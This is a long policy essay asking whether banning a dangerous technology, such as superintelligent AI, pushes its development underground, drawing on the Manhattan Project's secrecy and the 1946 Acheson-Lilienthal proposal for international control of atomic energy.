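# Can a Dangerous Technology Be Stopped by Banning It? Prohibition, Secret Development and the Manhattan Project

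## The claim that bans push dangerous work underground

A standard objection to banning a dangerous technology is that whoever still wants it will carry on in secret, out of reach of inspectors and critics, and everyone else will face the same danger with less warning. On this view, it would be safer to keep the work legal and supervise it closely. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the obvious example of how much a state can hide, although its secrecy did not result from a ban.

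The objection has been applied to whole fields of research since at least 2000. That year Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for the "relinquishment" of research on self-replicating technologies such as nanobots. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that giving up broad areas would only send them underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and would leave the expertise with the least responsible people. But he accepted a guideline under which nanotechnologists would give up building machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and he wanted regulators to oversee the rest.

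### What a ban forbids

A ban, or prohibition, makes an activity illegal for everyone it covers, however careful they are. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met. Oversight allows the activity but imposes requirements such as licences, inspections, audits and reporting.

Public debate runs these together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would hold until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) attacks this as a ban, but a ban with conditions for lifting it is a moratorium. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*,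 backs the same demand and calls it a moratorium, a prohibition and a pause within a single article. The difference bears on the underground argument. A moratorium gives a developer something to wait for, while a permanent ban leaves only the choice between quitting and hiding. (If nobody expects the condition ever to hold, the two come to much the same thing.)

Bans also differ in whether they forbid using a technology, possessing it or developing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all three. Under Article I, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Obligations* page, states may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. Article 5, as the German regulator summarises it in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, forbids anyone to place certain manipulative or surveillance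 systems on the market, put them into service or use them, but the list does not include development. By contrast, the American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), stop anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits.

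The argument that bans push dangerous work underground is much stronger against bans on development than against bans on use or possession. If the law forbids only use, a laboratory can keep working openly, and use tends to leave witnesses. Inspectors enforcing a ban on possession have to find an object, while those enforcing a ban on development have to find an activity and perhaps distinguish it from permitted research that looks much the same.

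Most real regimes combine a ban with oversight. The Chemical Weapons Convention outlaws the weapons completely, but many toxic chemicals and their precursors have lawful uses. The OPCW, the treaty's own organisation, explains in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that each member state therefore submits declarations within 30 days of joining and accepts verification, meaning checks that members are keeping the agreement. Any member that doubts another can also request a surprise "challenge inspection", which the other has no right to refuse. The EU AI Act is similar. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide, lists ten practices that are banned outright and a class of high-risk systems that stay legal but have to go through a conformity assessment. Even the draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would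 keep today's safe AI applications available and make verification a key part of the agreement.

Every licensing scheme also contains a small ban, because a licence has force only if unlicensed work is illegal. People can evade that ban in secret too.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the underground argument needs five premises:

1. A ban leaves the demand for the technology in place.
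2. Some capable actor therefore continues in secret.
3. Nobody catches that actor in time.
4. Secret work is more dangerous than open work.
5. Oversight would have kept the work visible at lower risk.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that countries had so much to gain from AI that some would refuse to sign a pause and others would sign and cheat. Belrose also predicted that illegal laboratories would appear inside the countries that paused and use computing hardware abroad to escape detection. These laboratories would presumably care less about safety than legal ones.

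Demand for a technology survives a ban, but the importance of this is easy to overstate, because a law can still remove the investors, the salaries and the customers. The second premise needs the word "capable" because wanting the technology is not enough to build it. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a ban, points out that a cutting-edge AI currently takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. A hobbyist is therefore no threat to a ban of that kind, though a state with a weapons budget might be.

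Underground development is work that people continue in secret because a law forbids it, or because they expect one to. A covert programme is a secret project that a state runs or protects, whether or not any ban applies. Displacement means that the work moves to another country, another actor or a substitute technology that the rule does not cover, where it may continue openly. Much of the argument that bans push work underground is really about displacement. In Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), Sam Raus objects that China would not comply with an American ban. That may well be right, but the objection does not depend on concealment. The remedy would be a wider agreement, whereas the remedy for concealment is better detection. Some advocates of a ban accept the point about displacement. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour decline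 to support a ban on new American data centres partly because it would leave others free to build dangerous AI elsewhere.

Inspectors must find a secret project before it succeeds, and even a week afterwards is too late. The project, however, has to stay hidden until it succeeds. If it needs ten years and inspectors find it after five, they have found it in time.

Driving work underground could make it more dangerous in two ways. First, it could change who does the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so weak enforcement hurts them but not the others. Second, even if the same people did the work, secrecy would make it harder for them to ask outsiders to check it or to warn others about an accident. But hiding takes money and time, and a slow, underfunded project may be less dangerous than a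 well-funded one.

The case for regulating instead of banning depends on the premise about oversight, which gets the least attention. Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems in place of a ban on superintelligence. Such measures reach developers who would rather operate legally, but someone prepared to defy a ban may be equally prepared to skip an audit. For regulation to keep dangerous work more visible than a ban would, some developers must be willing to submit to inspection who would hide from a ban. Such developers probably exist in most fields. How many there are, and whether they include the dangerous ones, are factual questions, but people who make this argument tend to assume the answers.

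### Leaking, failing and backfiring

A ban leaks if some of the forbidden work continues, fails if the risk stays about where it was, and backfires if the risk ends up higher than it would have been with no rule at all. Someone who accepts only some of the premises gets a weaker conclusion, but people often argue for a weaker conclusion and then state the strong one.

The economist Albert Hirschman made much the same distinction in 1991, in a passage that Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces. He used "futility thesis" for the claim that a reform will have no effect, and "perversity thesis" for the claim that it will worsen the problem it addresses. The New York Review of Books found both in the debate over guns, where opponents of gun control say that restrictions will increase violence and also that they will have essentially no effect, which cannot both be true of the same restriction.

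Alcohol prohibition in the United States pushed some drinking underground, but the harm from drinking still fell in the early years. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921) recorded the complaint that drinkers could still get alcohol but were paying outrageous prices for very harmful stuff. Yet the Cooperative Commission on the Study of Alcoholism, quoted in *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, reported that problem drinking fell substantially in the early years, and that deaths from liver cirrhosis, hospital admissions for alcoholism and arrests for public drunkenness also fell. *Alcohol as cultural asset*, a German history, agrees about the early success but adds that illegal drinking grew over the years and that the Mafia made a great deal of money from it. Whether the ban succeeded therefore depends on the year, and on whether one looks at health or organized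 crime.

A small sum shows what backfiring requires. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let r, the residual share, be the fraction of the original activity that continues after the ban, wherever it continues. Let m, the danger multiplier, be how many times more dangerous a unit of work becomes when people do it in secret. Then

risk after the ban = risk before the ban × r × m

and the ban raises total risk only if r × m is greater than 1.

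Suppose that 10% of the work continues after a ban (r = 0.1) and that each unit of it is five times as dangerous as before (m = 5). Then r × m is 0.5, so the ban has halved the risk. This ban would increase the risk only if m exceeded 10.

The break-even multiplier is 1/r, so it rises quickly as enforcement improves. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* concedes that an underground network of researchers might form, but estimates that outlawing the publication of clever new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to police and intelligence agencies. If that means r is 0.1%, the break-even multiplier would be 1,000. This reading is generous to the ban, because the 99.9% is a guess and counts people, whereas r measures work. If the holdouts include some of the ablest researchers, r is larger than their numbers suggest. It is larger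 still if rivals respond to the ban by doing more work, as Belrose expected of governments outside a pause, and in principle r could then exceed 1.

A ban backfires only if it leaves the risk higher than having no rule would. Doing better than oversight is harder. If licensing and inspection would have cut the risk by 70%, then the ban in the example, which cut it by 50%, is the worse policy even though it did not backfire. Advocates of oversight can therefore make their case without claiming that r × m is greater than 1.

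A ban can also backfire even if no one works in secret. Belrose argued that if the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years during a pause, AI systems would become at least 16 times faster after ten years, and lifting the pause would release the whole gain at once.

### When one success is enough

Multiplying r by m treats risk as the sum of many small harms, which works well enough for drinking but badly for some weapons. If a single success anywhere would be a catastrophe, the important quantities are the chance that anybody succeeds and the time before it happens.

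Ralph Merkle, another of Joy's critics, took this argument to its extreme in an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said that relinquishment is not effective at all unless it is 100% effective, because if it is 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% will develop the technology. By the calculation above, such a ban backfires only if secret work is more than 10,000 times as dangerous as open work. Merkle would say this is beside the point, because somebody still builds the technology.

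He is partly right. Adding up the risks of separate projects is most misleading when a catastrophe is already close to certain, as the same hypothetical ban illustrates. Suppose there are n independent projects, each with a chance p of causing the catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 99% for 100 projects at 5% each. If the ban leaves 10 projects, each five times as dangerous at 25%, the expected number of catastrophes halves from 5 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one falls only to about 94%. The discrepancy nearly disappears when the risks are lower. If each of the original projects had a 0.05% chance, the same ban would cut the overall chance from roughly 4.9% to 2.5%, or nearly in half.

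Merkle leaves out the value of delay. If a ban means a technology takes twenty years to develop instead of five, it gives fifteen more years for safety research or better detection, even if someone eventually succeeds. How long such a delay can last is uncertain. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the case for restraint is strong in the ideal case, but warns that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. As algorithms improve, any compute that has escaped the restrictions can do more.

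In these cases, the danger multiplier m also depends on whether anyone knows how to build the technology safely. If a careful developer would have done so, leaving the work to a careless one could make m enormous. If nobody knows how, m is close to 1, because an open laboratory would have caused the same disaster. The debate over AI divides fairly closely along these lines. Articles in Mindplex and Townhall, and the opponents paraphrased in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, expect a ban to leave superintelligence to less trustworthy states or to outlaws. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and the If Anyone Builds It companion reply that superintelligence threatens everyone, whoever develops it, and that international enforcement could deter or stop those who try.

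## What the Manhattan Project kept secret, and from whom

Physicists began the secrecy around the atomic bomb before the American government had a bomb project, and when no law prohibited the work. In Berlin at the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons broke into lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as fission, the splitting of the atom's nucleus. Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States in January 1939. Stuewer recounts in *Bringing the news of fission to America* (1985) that Bohr made sure Meitner and Frisch got credit for their explanation.

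Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, was worried about Germany. If each fission released neutrons that split further atoms, there would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard had applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and offered it to the British Admiralty on condition that it stayed secret. According to Physics Today (1976), his colleagues in Britain suspected him of wanting money and found the idea of secrecy in science "entirely alien".

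### Physicists censor themselves

Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on fission. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller met Enrico Fermi in Washington to argue over papers bound for the *Physical Review*. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's decision. Within a day or two they learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had already published similar results. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in February asking him to hold back, and Joliot-Curie refused when the physicists in America repeated the request that spring. His refusal was enough to defeat the effort, because the others gained little by withholding results that anyone could read in a French paper.

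The war changed scientists' minds about secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, the National Research Council set up a committee in April 1940 that got most scientists to withhold papers on sensitive subjects, especially uranium fission. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a letter on what turned out to be plutonium, and it did not appear until 1946. APS News (2024) reports that the journal's editor put the letter on a list of 18 letters and articles he sent to the president of the American Physical Society, to give him a chance to stop their publication.

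None of this was a ban. The physicists carried on with the research and held back only the results.

In 1940 Fermi measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, which made it a possible moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can keep going. Under pressure from Szilard, he did not publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurement came out badly for graphite, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) finds that German graphite really was too impure, which weakens the well-known story that Fermi and Szilard's silence wrecked the German effort. German firms made graphite from Ruhr coke, which had up to roughly twice the impurities of the American petroleum coke that the British blockade had cut off in January 1940. Even Fermi and Szilard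 gave up on graphite in February 1941, until an unusually pure coke turned up in Pennsylvania later that year. Fermi's figure might have shown German physicists that purer graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have needed a source of it.

The halt in publication was also a clue that secret work had begun. By the usual account, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through Western journals early in 1942 for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject altogether. From the journals alone, without intelligence reports, he guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. How much the letter influenced Soviet decisions is unclear, because Soviet agents in Britain had already reported on British research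 in 1941.

### A secret the size of an industry

President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having "extremely powerful bombs", according to the Department of Energy's short history of the project (2010). The work stayed small for two years. Pearl Harbor brought a sense of urgency, heightened by fear that Germany was ahead, according to OSTI, the department's scientific information office.

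On 16 December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, presented his plans to a small group that included the Vice-President and the Secretary of War. He expected the physics, engineering plans and pilot plants to cost four or five million dollars. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Army was to take over when full-scale construction began. It did so in 1942. Bush and his colleagues wanted the Army's security, and the Corps of Engineers also knew how to build very large plants, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes.

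The Manhattan Project built its production plants mainly at two sites. The Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Towns grew up around the work, and the Army's history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), devotes a chapter to each state's communities.

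Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that by February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima that August, he put the total cost at $2 billion and the peak construction workforce at 125,000.

Congress paid for the project, but most of its members did not know it. At first the Army used general appropriations to the Corps of Engineers. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much to take from those funds. That February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. The seven promised to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

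In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes tracing $800 million of the project's funding to a clause headed "expediting production" in a 1944 military spending bill. She read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody had asked about it.

A few members of Congress asked questions. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman wanted to inspect the Hanford site, the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who regularly looked for military waste, threatened in February 1945 to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that the project was the Army's most secret and most important, and that he did not know the nature of it himself. He then recommended that the department show Engel a rough breakdown of its spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy him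 for the time being. In May, Engel and four other congressmen toured the Tennessee site for two days and came away ready to support the next budget.

### What each person knew

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". It meant telling people everything they needed to know for their own jobs and nothing more. Managers divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could tell much from one part. They had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and spread orders for raw materials across several firms. Most workers did not know what their own plant produced, and at the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee officials gave them a plausible but false explanation.

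Scientists had more freedom, though less than they wanted. A June 1943 agreement between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos named the people who could exchange information and listed subjects they could not discuss, including the timetable. However, there was little compartmentalisation within the Chicago project's scientific groups, according to *The early development of neutron diffraction*.

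Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that these barriers had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put together what different groups knew about producing uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Groves thought the barriers had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Both men were defending positions from old quarrels, and neither claim can be tested, because the project cannot be rerun without the barriers.

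Newspapers and broadcasters agreed voluntarily not to mention atomic energy, and the project's staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. The Office of Censorship, which ran the voluntary code, understood the problem that Flerov's guess illustrates. It advised the Army to let local papers near Hanford and Clinton report on matters such as land purchases, because a total blackout would attract more attention than routine local news.

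Even so, information leaked often. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) draws on the project's own declassified history, which records over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Other leaks were closer to the truth. Late that year several Tennessee newspapers carried a remark by the head of the state's draft system that the Clinton works was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors got the story withdrawn before it spread far.

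The project's secrecy failed most seriously against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. Army and FBI investigators caught people passing information to Soviet officials at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944, but they missed the more important spies at Los Alamos until the war was over. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team there, had already been working for Soviet intelligence in Britain. Theodore Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to help. Both men gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Having it from two sources reassured Soviet officials that it was not American disinformation, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in 1949. The spying probably saved them time, though they would very likely have built a bomb within a few years without it.

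Groves had knowingly accepted part of this risk because he needed rare experts quickly and put the speed of the work ahead of security clearance. In a November 1946 letter, reproduced in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he admitted that he had cleared certain people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, generally because the project could not do without their knowledge. Anyone running a secret project that depends on a small pool of specialists is likely to face the same choice.

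The secrecy seems to have worked against Germany, its main target. American investigators found no Axis espionage against the project during the war. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of ignorance, since German officials might have heard something and not believed it. There was at least one rumour, apparently by way of Lisbon, of an American atomic bomb meant for Dresden. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading reactor physicist, recalled that when an official asked him about such a weapon, he said it was extremely unlikely because it would take an enormous industrial effort.

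A government can hide a project the size of the Manhattan Project, at least for three years and from some people. The United States mostly hid the project's purpose. Anybody living near Hanford could see that the government was building something huge, and a *Washington Post* columnist wrote about a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State.

The Soviet government was among those who found out, and this matters a good deal to the argument about bans, because governments that sign a treaty have to catch one another cheating and also have intelligence services. Not all of them would do as well as the Soviet Union, which had a large official staff in the United States and could appeal to sympathisers who felt that an ally deserved to know. The secrecy also relied on the war. Groves's security officers counted more on patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front than on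 punishment. A democratic government hiding a project that its own treaty forbade could expect much less loyalty of that kind, though a dictatorship might not need it.

### A race with no one else in it

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. According to Park and colleagues, two arms of the German state had each gathered physicists to study fission that April, months before Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt. American fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, warned Bush that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this and was assuming that the Germans knew what the Americans knew.

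He was largely right about what they knew, but they had drawn the opposite conclusion. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be worth pursuing during the war, and kept only a modest reactor research programme.

It took the Allies more than two years to be sure of this:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It could account for Heisenberg's movements too easily, and it saw no sign of industrial construction.
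- In January 1944 Groves replied that he could not accept this as final. German scientists had taken an early interest in the problem, and reports kept coming in that Germany had enough raw material.
- In February 1944 Stimson told the House leaders that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed the senators in June, he put the race in the past tense.
- In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, reported that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

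Groves sent Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies. They went through captured papers, inspected laboratories, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. They found that the German work had never got beyond the laboratory. Atomic Archive dates the collapse of the German bomb effort to mid-1942. Groves had some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had the German scientists and their uranium in custody.

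The German programme that the Allies were racing against did not have a working reactor, let alone a bomb. A reactor works when each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next, a ratio of 1 or more. Heisenberg's last experiment, in April 1945, reached about 0.94. He later claimed that a little more uranium would have been enough, but Park and colleagues have calculated that he needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, more of each than Germany is likely to have had in total. Their calculation doesn't show what an all-out German programme might have achieved, since the stocks were small partly because of German decisions and Allied sabotage.

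Very few people stopped work when they learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, asked to leave Los Alamos at the end of 1944 and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he says he had joined to deter Hitler, so the news removed his whole reason for being there. The security chief at Los Alamos would not let him tell his colleagues why he was leaving. From conversations before and after his departure, he gathered that the most common reason others stayed was scientific curiosity. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the bomb and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

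The story of Rotblat's departure is probably simpler than what happened. Wellerstein reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out. He was still a Polish citizen, and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had diplomatic reasons to remove members who were not British. If Brown is right, even fewer people left on principle, perhaps nobody. Rotblat also stayed for about eight months after hearing Groves say over dinner, in March 1944, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

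Meanwhile, the project's official purpose had changed. In April 1945 Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help to win the war sooner, and that continued American leadership in atomic weapons would make the country much safer. He did not mention a German bomb as a reason.

Fear of a rival therefore explains the project's start much better than its continuation. By the time the fear had gone, the government had spent over a billion dollars and the bomb was nearly ready. This should discourage anyone who expects a race to end once the participants learn that they have no rival. The project also shows that a race can continue without an actual opponent. The British had a fairly accurate picture of the German programme by the end of 1943, but Groves set their assessment aside because failing to find a project does not prove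 that there isn't one.

The Manhattan Project is also cited as proof that fear of a rival will drive the development of a dangerous technology whatever the law says, but it can't prove this because no law stood in the way. The closest test was Congress's control of spending, where officials got around the ordinary rules by drawing on general funds and turning away a Senate committee. That is some evidence that they would have bent other rules too. It is also evidence against the view that legal work stays visible, since the project was entirely lawful and still escaped oversight.

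### Would a ban have driven the bomb underground?

Nothing in the Manhattan Project's history directly supports the claim that banning a technology would drive its development underground. Gaylord Harnwell, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 1946 that activity in nuclear physics "went underground" in 1941, according to Physics Today (2012). But he was complaining about wartime secrecy around legal research. The serious proposals to outlaw the bomb or put the dangerous work under international control came in 1946, after the United States had used two bombs.

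A defender of the underground argument could reply that the case still shows that a frightened and capable state can develop a weapon in secret. The United States hid the bomb when it had no ban to evade, so it could presumably have hidden it under a ban as well. That seems right, and it lends some support to the premise that a capable actor will continue in secret.

It also undermines another part of the same argument. The case against bans compares secret work under a ban with open work under oversight, but nobody in wartime was proposing to build an atomic bomb openly. Since the work would have been secret with or without a ban, a ban could not have made it more dangerous by hiding it. In the earlier calculation, the danger multiplier m would have been close to 1, and any reduction in the amount of work would have been a gain. This reasoning applies to weapons that states want for a war,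 but much less clearly to a technology that companies would otherwise develop in public.

We can only guess what would have changed if governments had agreed in spring 1939 not to build fission weapons. They would have had only months between the discovery of fission and the war, and nobody yet knew whether a bomb was possible or how much uranium it would take. Research on reactors, which make plutonium, would presumably have stayed legal. Germany had already broken the limits on its armed forces in the Treaty of Versailles, so Szilard would have expected it to break this promise too, and with no inspectors in Germany he could not have learned otherwise. Britain and the United States would most likely have broken the ban themselves by starting secret programmes as insurance, which is the kind of secret development the underground argument predicts.

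If the United States had agreed to a ban on atomic bombs and kept to it, there would probably have been no bomb in 1945, and perhaps none for several years after that. Germany was not close to building one, with or without a ban. Britain, according to the Department of Energy, did not have the resources for a full-scale programme while it was fighting for survival, and the Soviet Union later saved time by copying an American design. A ban might also have given more scientists a reason to refuse to work on the bomb, or made the seven congressional leaders think harder before they hid the money for it. But Roosevelt would have had to keep to the agreement while refugee physicists told him that Hitler was breaking it, with no way to find out that Germany had settled for a modest research programme.

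## The 1946 plans: outlaw the bomb or take over the dangerous work

Within months of Hiroshima, governments were discussing how to get rid of the bomb. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 with no votes against. Its members were to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and to protect countries that complied from those that cheated.

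The Americans needed a plan to take to the United Nations. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that included Bush and Groves, which gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, taught the others the physics and wrote most of the text. The State Department published their report in March 1946, and it became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

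### Why a promise was not enough

The consultants wrote that most people's first thought was to "outlaw" the bomb, but peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. Both start with uranium ore, and a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium. If countries could do all of this for peaceful purposes and promised only not to build a bomb, their neighbours could rely only on their good faith.

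That would put good faith under a lot of strain. An atomic bomb is most devastating as a surprise, so each government would worry that another was secretly preparing one. The consultants considered the objection that a country which had sincerely agreed to give up the bomb would have no strong reason to cheat. They replied that suspicion and fear of another country are strong incentives to begin "secret illicit operations". A government could therefore break the treaty without any aggressive aim. The Manhattan Project had started in much the same way, as a precaution in case Germany was building a bomb.

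This early version of the underground argument is better than many later ones because it explains why the demand for a weapon would survive a ban. The consultants wrote that a rule against making bomb material in national power reactors would "stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions". But the ban they were describing would let countries run the reactors and forbid only the misuse of what the reactors produce.

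The consultants started from the idea that inspectors could enforce such a ban, studied it in some detail and unanimously rejected it. Inspectors would have to watch every stage of every possible route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because a cheating operator would hide a process that the inspectors had never heard of and so could not look for.

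The consultants cited an estimate that inspecting a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers, would take 300 people. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that anyone good enough would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected bribes, threats and accusations of both, and thought Americans would resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

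Three hundred inspectors is not an absurd number for a plant that large and dangerous, but the consultants' main objection was political. As long as countries competed in work they could quickly turn to making weapons, they would fear one another too much for any police force to hold the system together.

### Making the mine itself illegal

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only its staff could do research on atomic explosives.

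Countries and companies could do safer work under licence. They could run research reactors too small to make a dangerous amount of plutonium, produce radioactive isotopes and, in time, operate power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. Its engineers would inspect the power reactors while visiting to give advice. The consultants hoped this would solve the recruitment problem, since able scientists might join a laboratory even if they would never join a police force.

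The plan would have made it illegal for any country to mine uranium, or to build a separation plant or a plutonium reactor, whatever it wanted the product for. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has not found a violation. Somebody has to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor, perhaps for years, to see whether any goes missing. If only the Authority may mine, finding an unauthorised mine is enough. The consultants called this a "red light" that needed no further evidence of bad intentions. The warning also comes at the start of the route to a bomb, when other countries still have time to respond. In general, a forbidden activity is easier to detect than the misuse of a permitted one, provided the activity is hard to hide.

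The consultants admitted that camouflage or a remote site could make any one illegal plant much harder to find. But they thought a programme large enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide", because it would need so many large and unusual operations, from the mine to the bomb.

The Manhattan Project partly supports the consultants, since the Army could hide the purpose of Hanford but not its size. Hiding the purpose might have been enough to evade a ban on making bombs. If plutonium plants themselves had been banned, coverage in the *Washington Post* would have given an inspector grounds to ask for a visit. The consultants suggested that the Authority present its suspicions to a body such as the International Court, which could then request access from the country concerned, but they acknowledged that this idea needed much more work. It also assumes that outsiders can see enough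 to become suspicious, which was much easier in Washington State than in the Soviet Union.

Both sides of the argument about bans can quote the consultants. They thought a treaty forbidding only the weapons would encourage secret work, as critics of bans argue. But they also rejected the usual alternative of leaving the dangerous work legal and inspecting it. They proposed a wider ban, which shifted the prohibition from the bomb, which is small enough to hide, to the mines and factories needed to make one.

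*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that atomic work continue under international management, including at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It opposes ending even research on atomic weapons, arguing that ignorance of what somebody might build would be dangerous. It also argues that an agency that only enforced prohibitions would fall behind and soon fail to recognise new ways of evading them.

The Authority's plants would have to stand on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. This created a risk of breakout, in which a country goes from apparent compliance to a finished weapon before others can respond. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. If the treaty collapsed, the major powers would at least begin the arms race from roughly the same position.

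### Where the technical assumptions failed

The line between safe and dangerous work depended heavily on denatured fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations, call denaturing a highly speculative idea that never worked out as hoped. Groves and several scientists criticised it soon after the plan appeared. Critics sometimes overlooked the consultants' own warning that a country with enough skill and equipment could remove the denaturant. But without a reliable way to make fuel harmless, many of the power reactors the consultants wanted to leave to individual countries would have counted as dangerous work, which those countries were forbidden to do.

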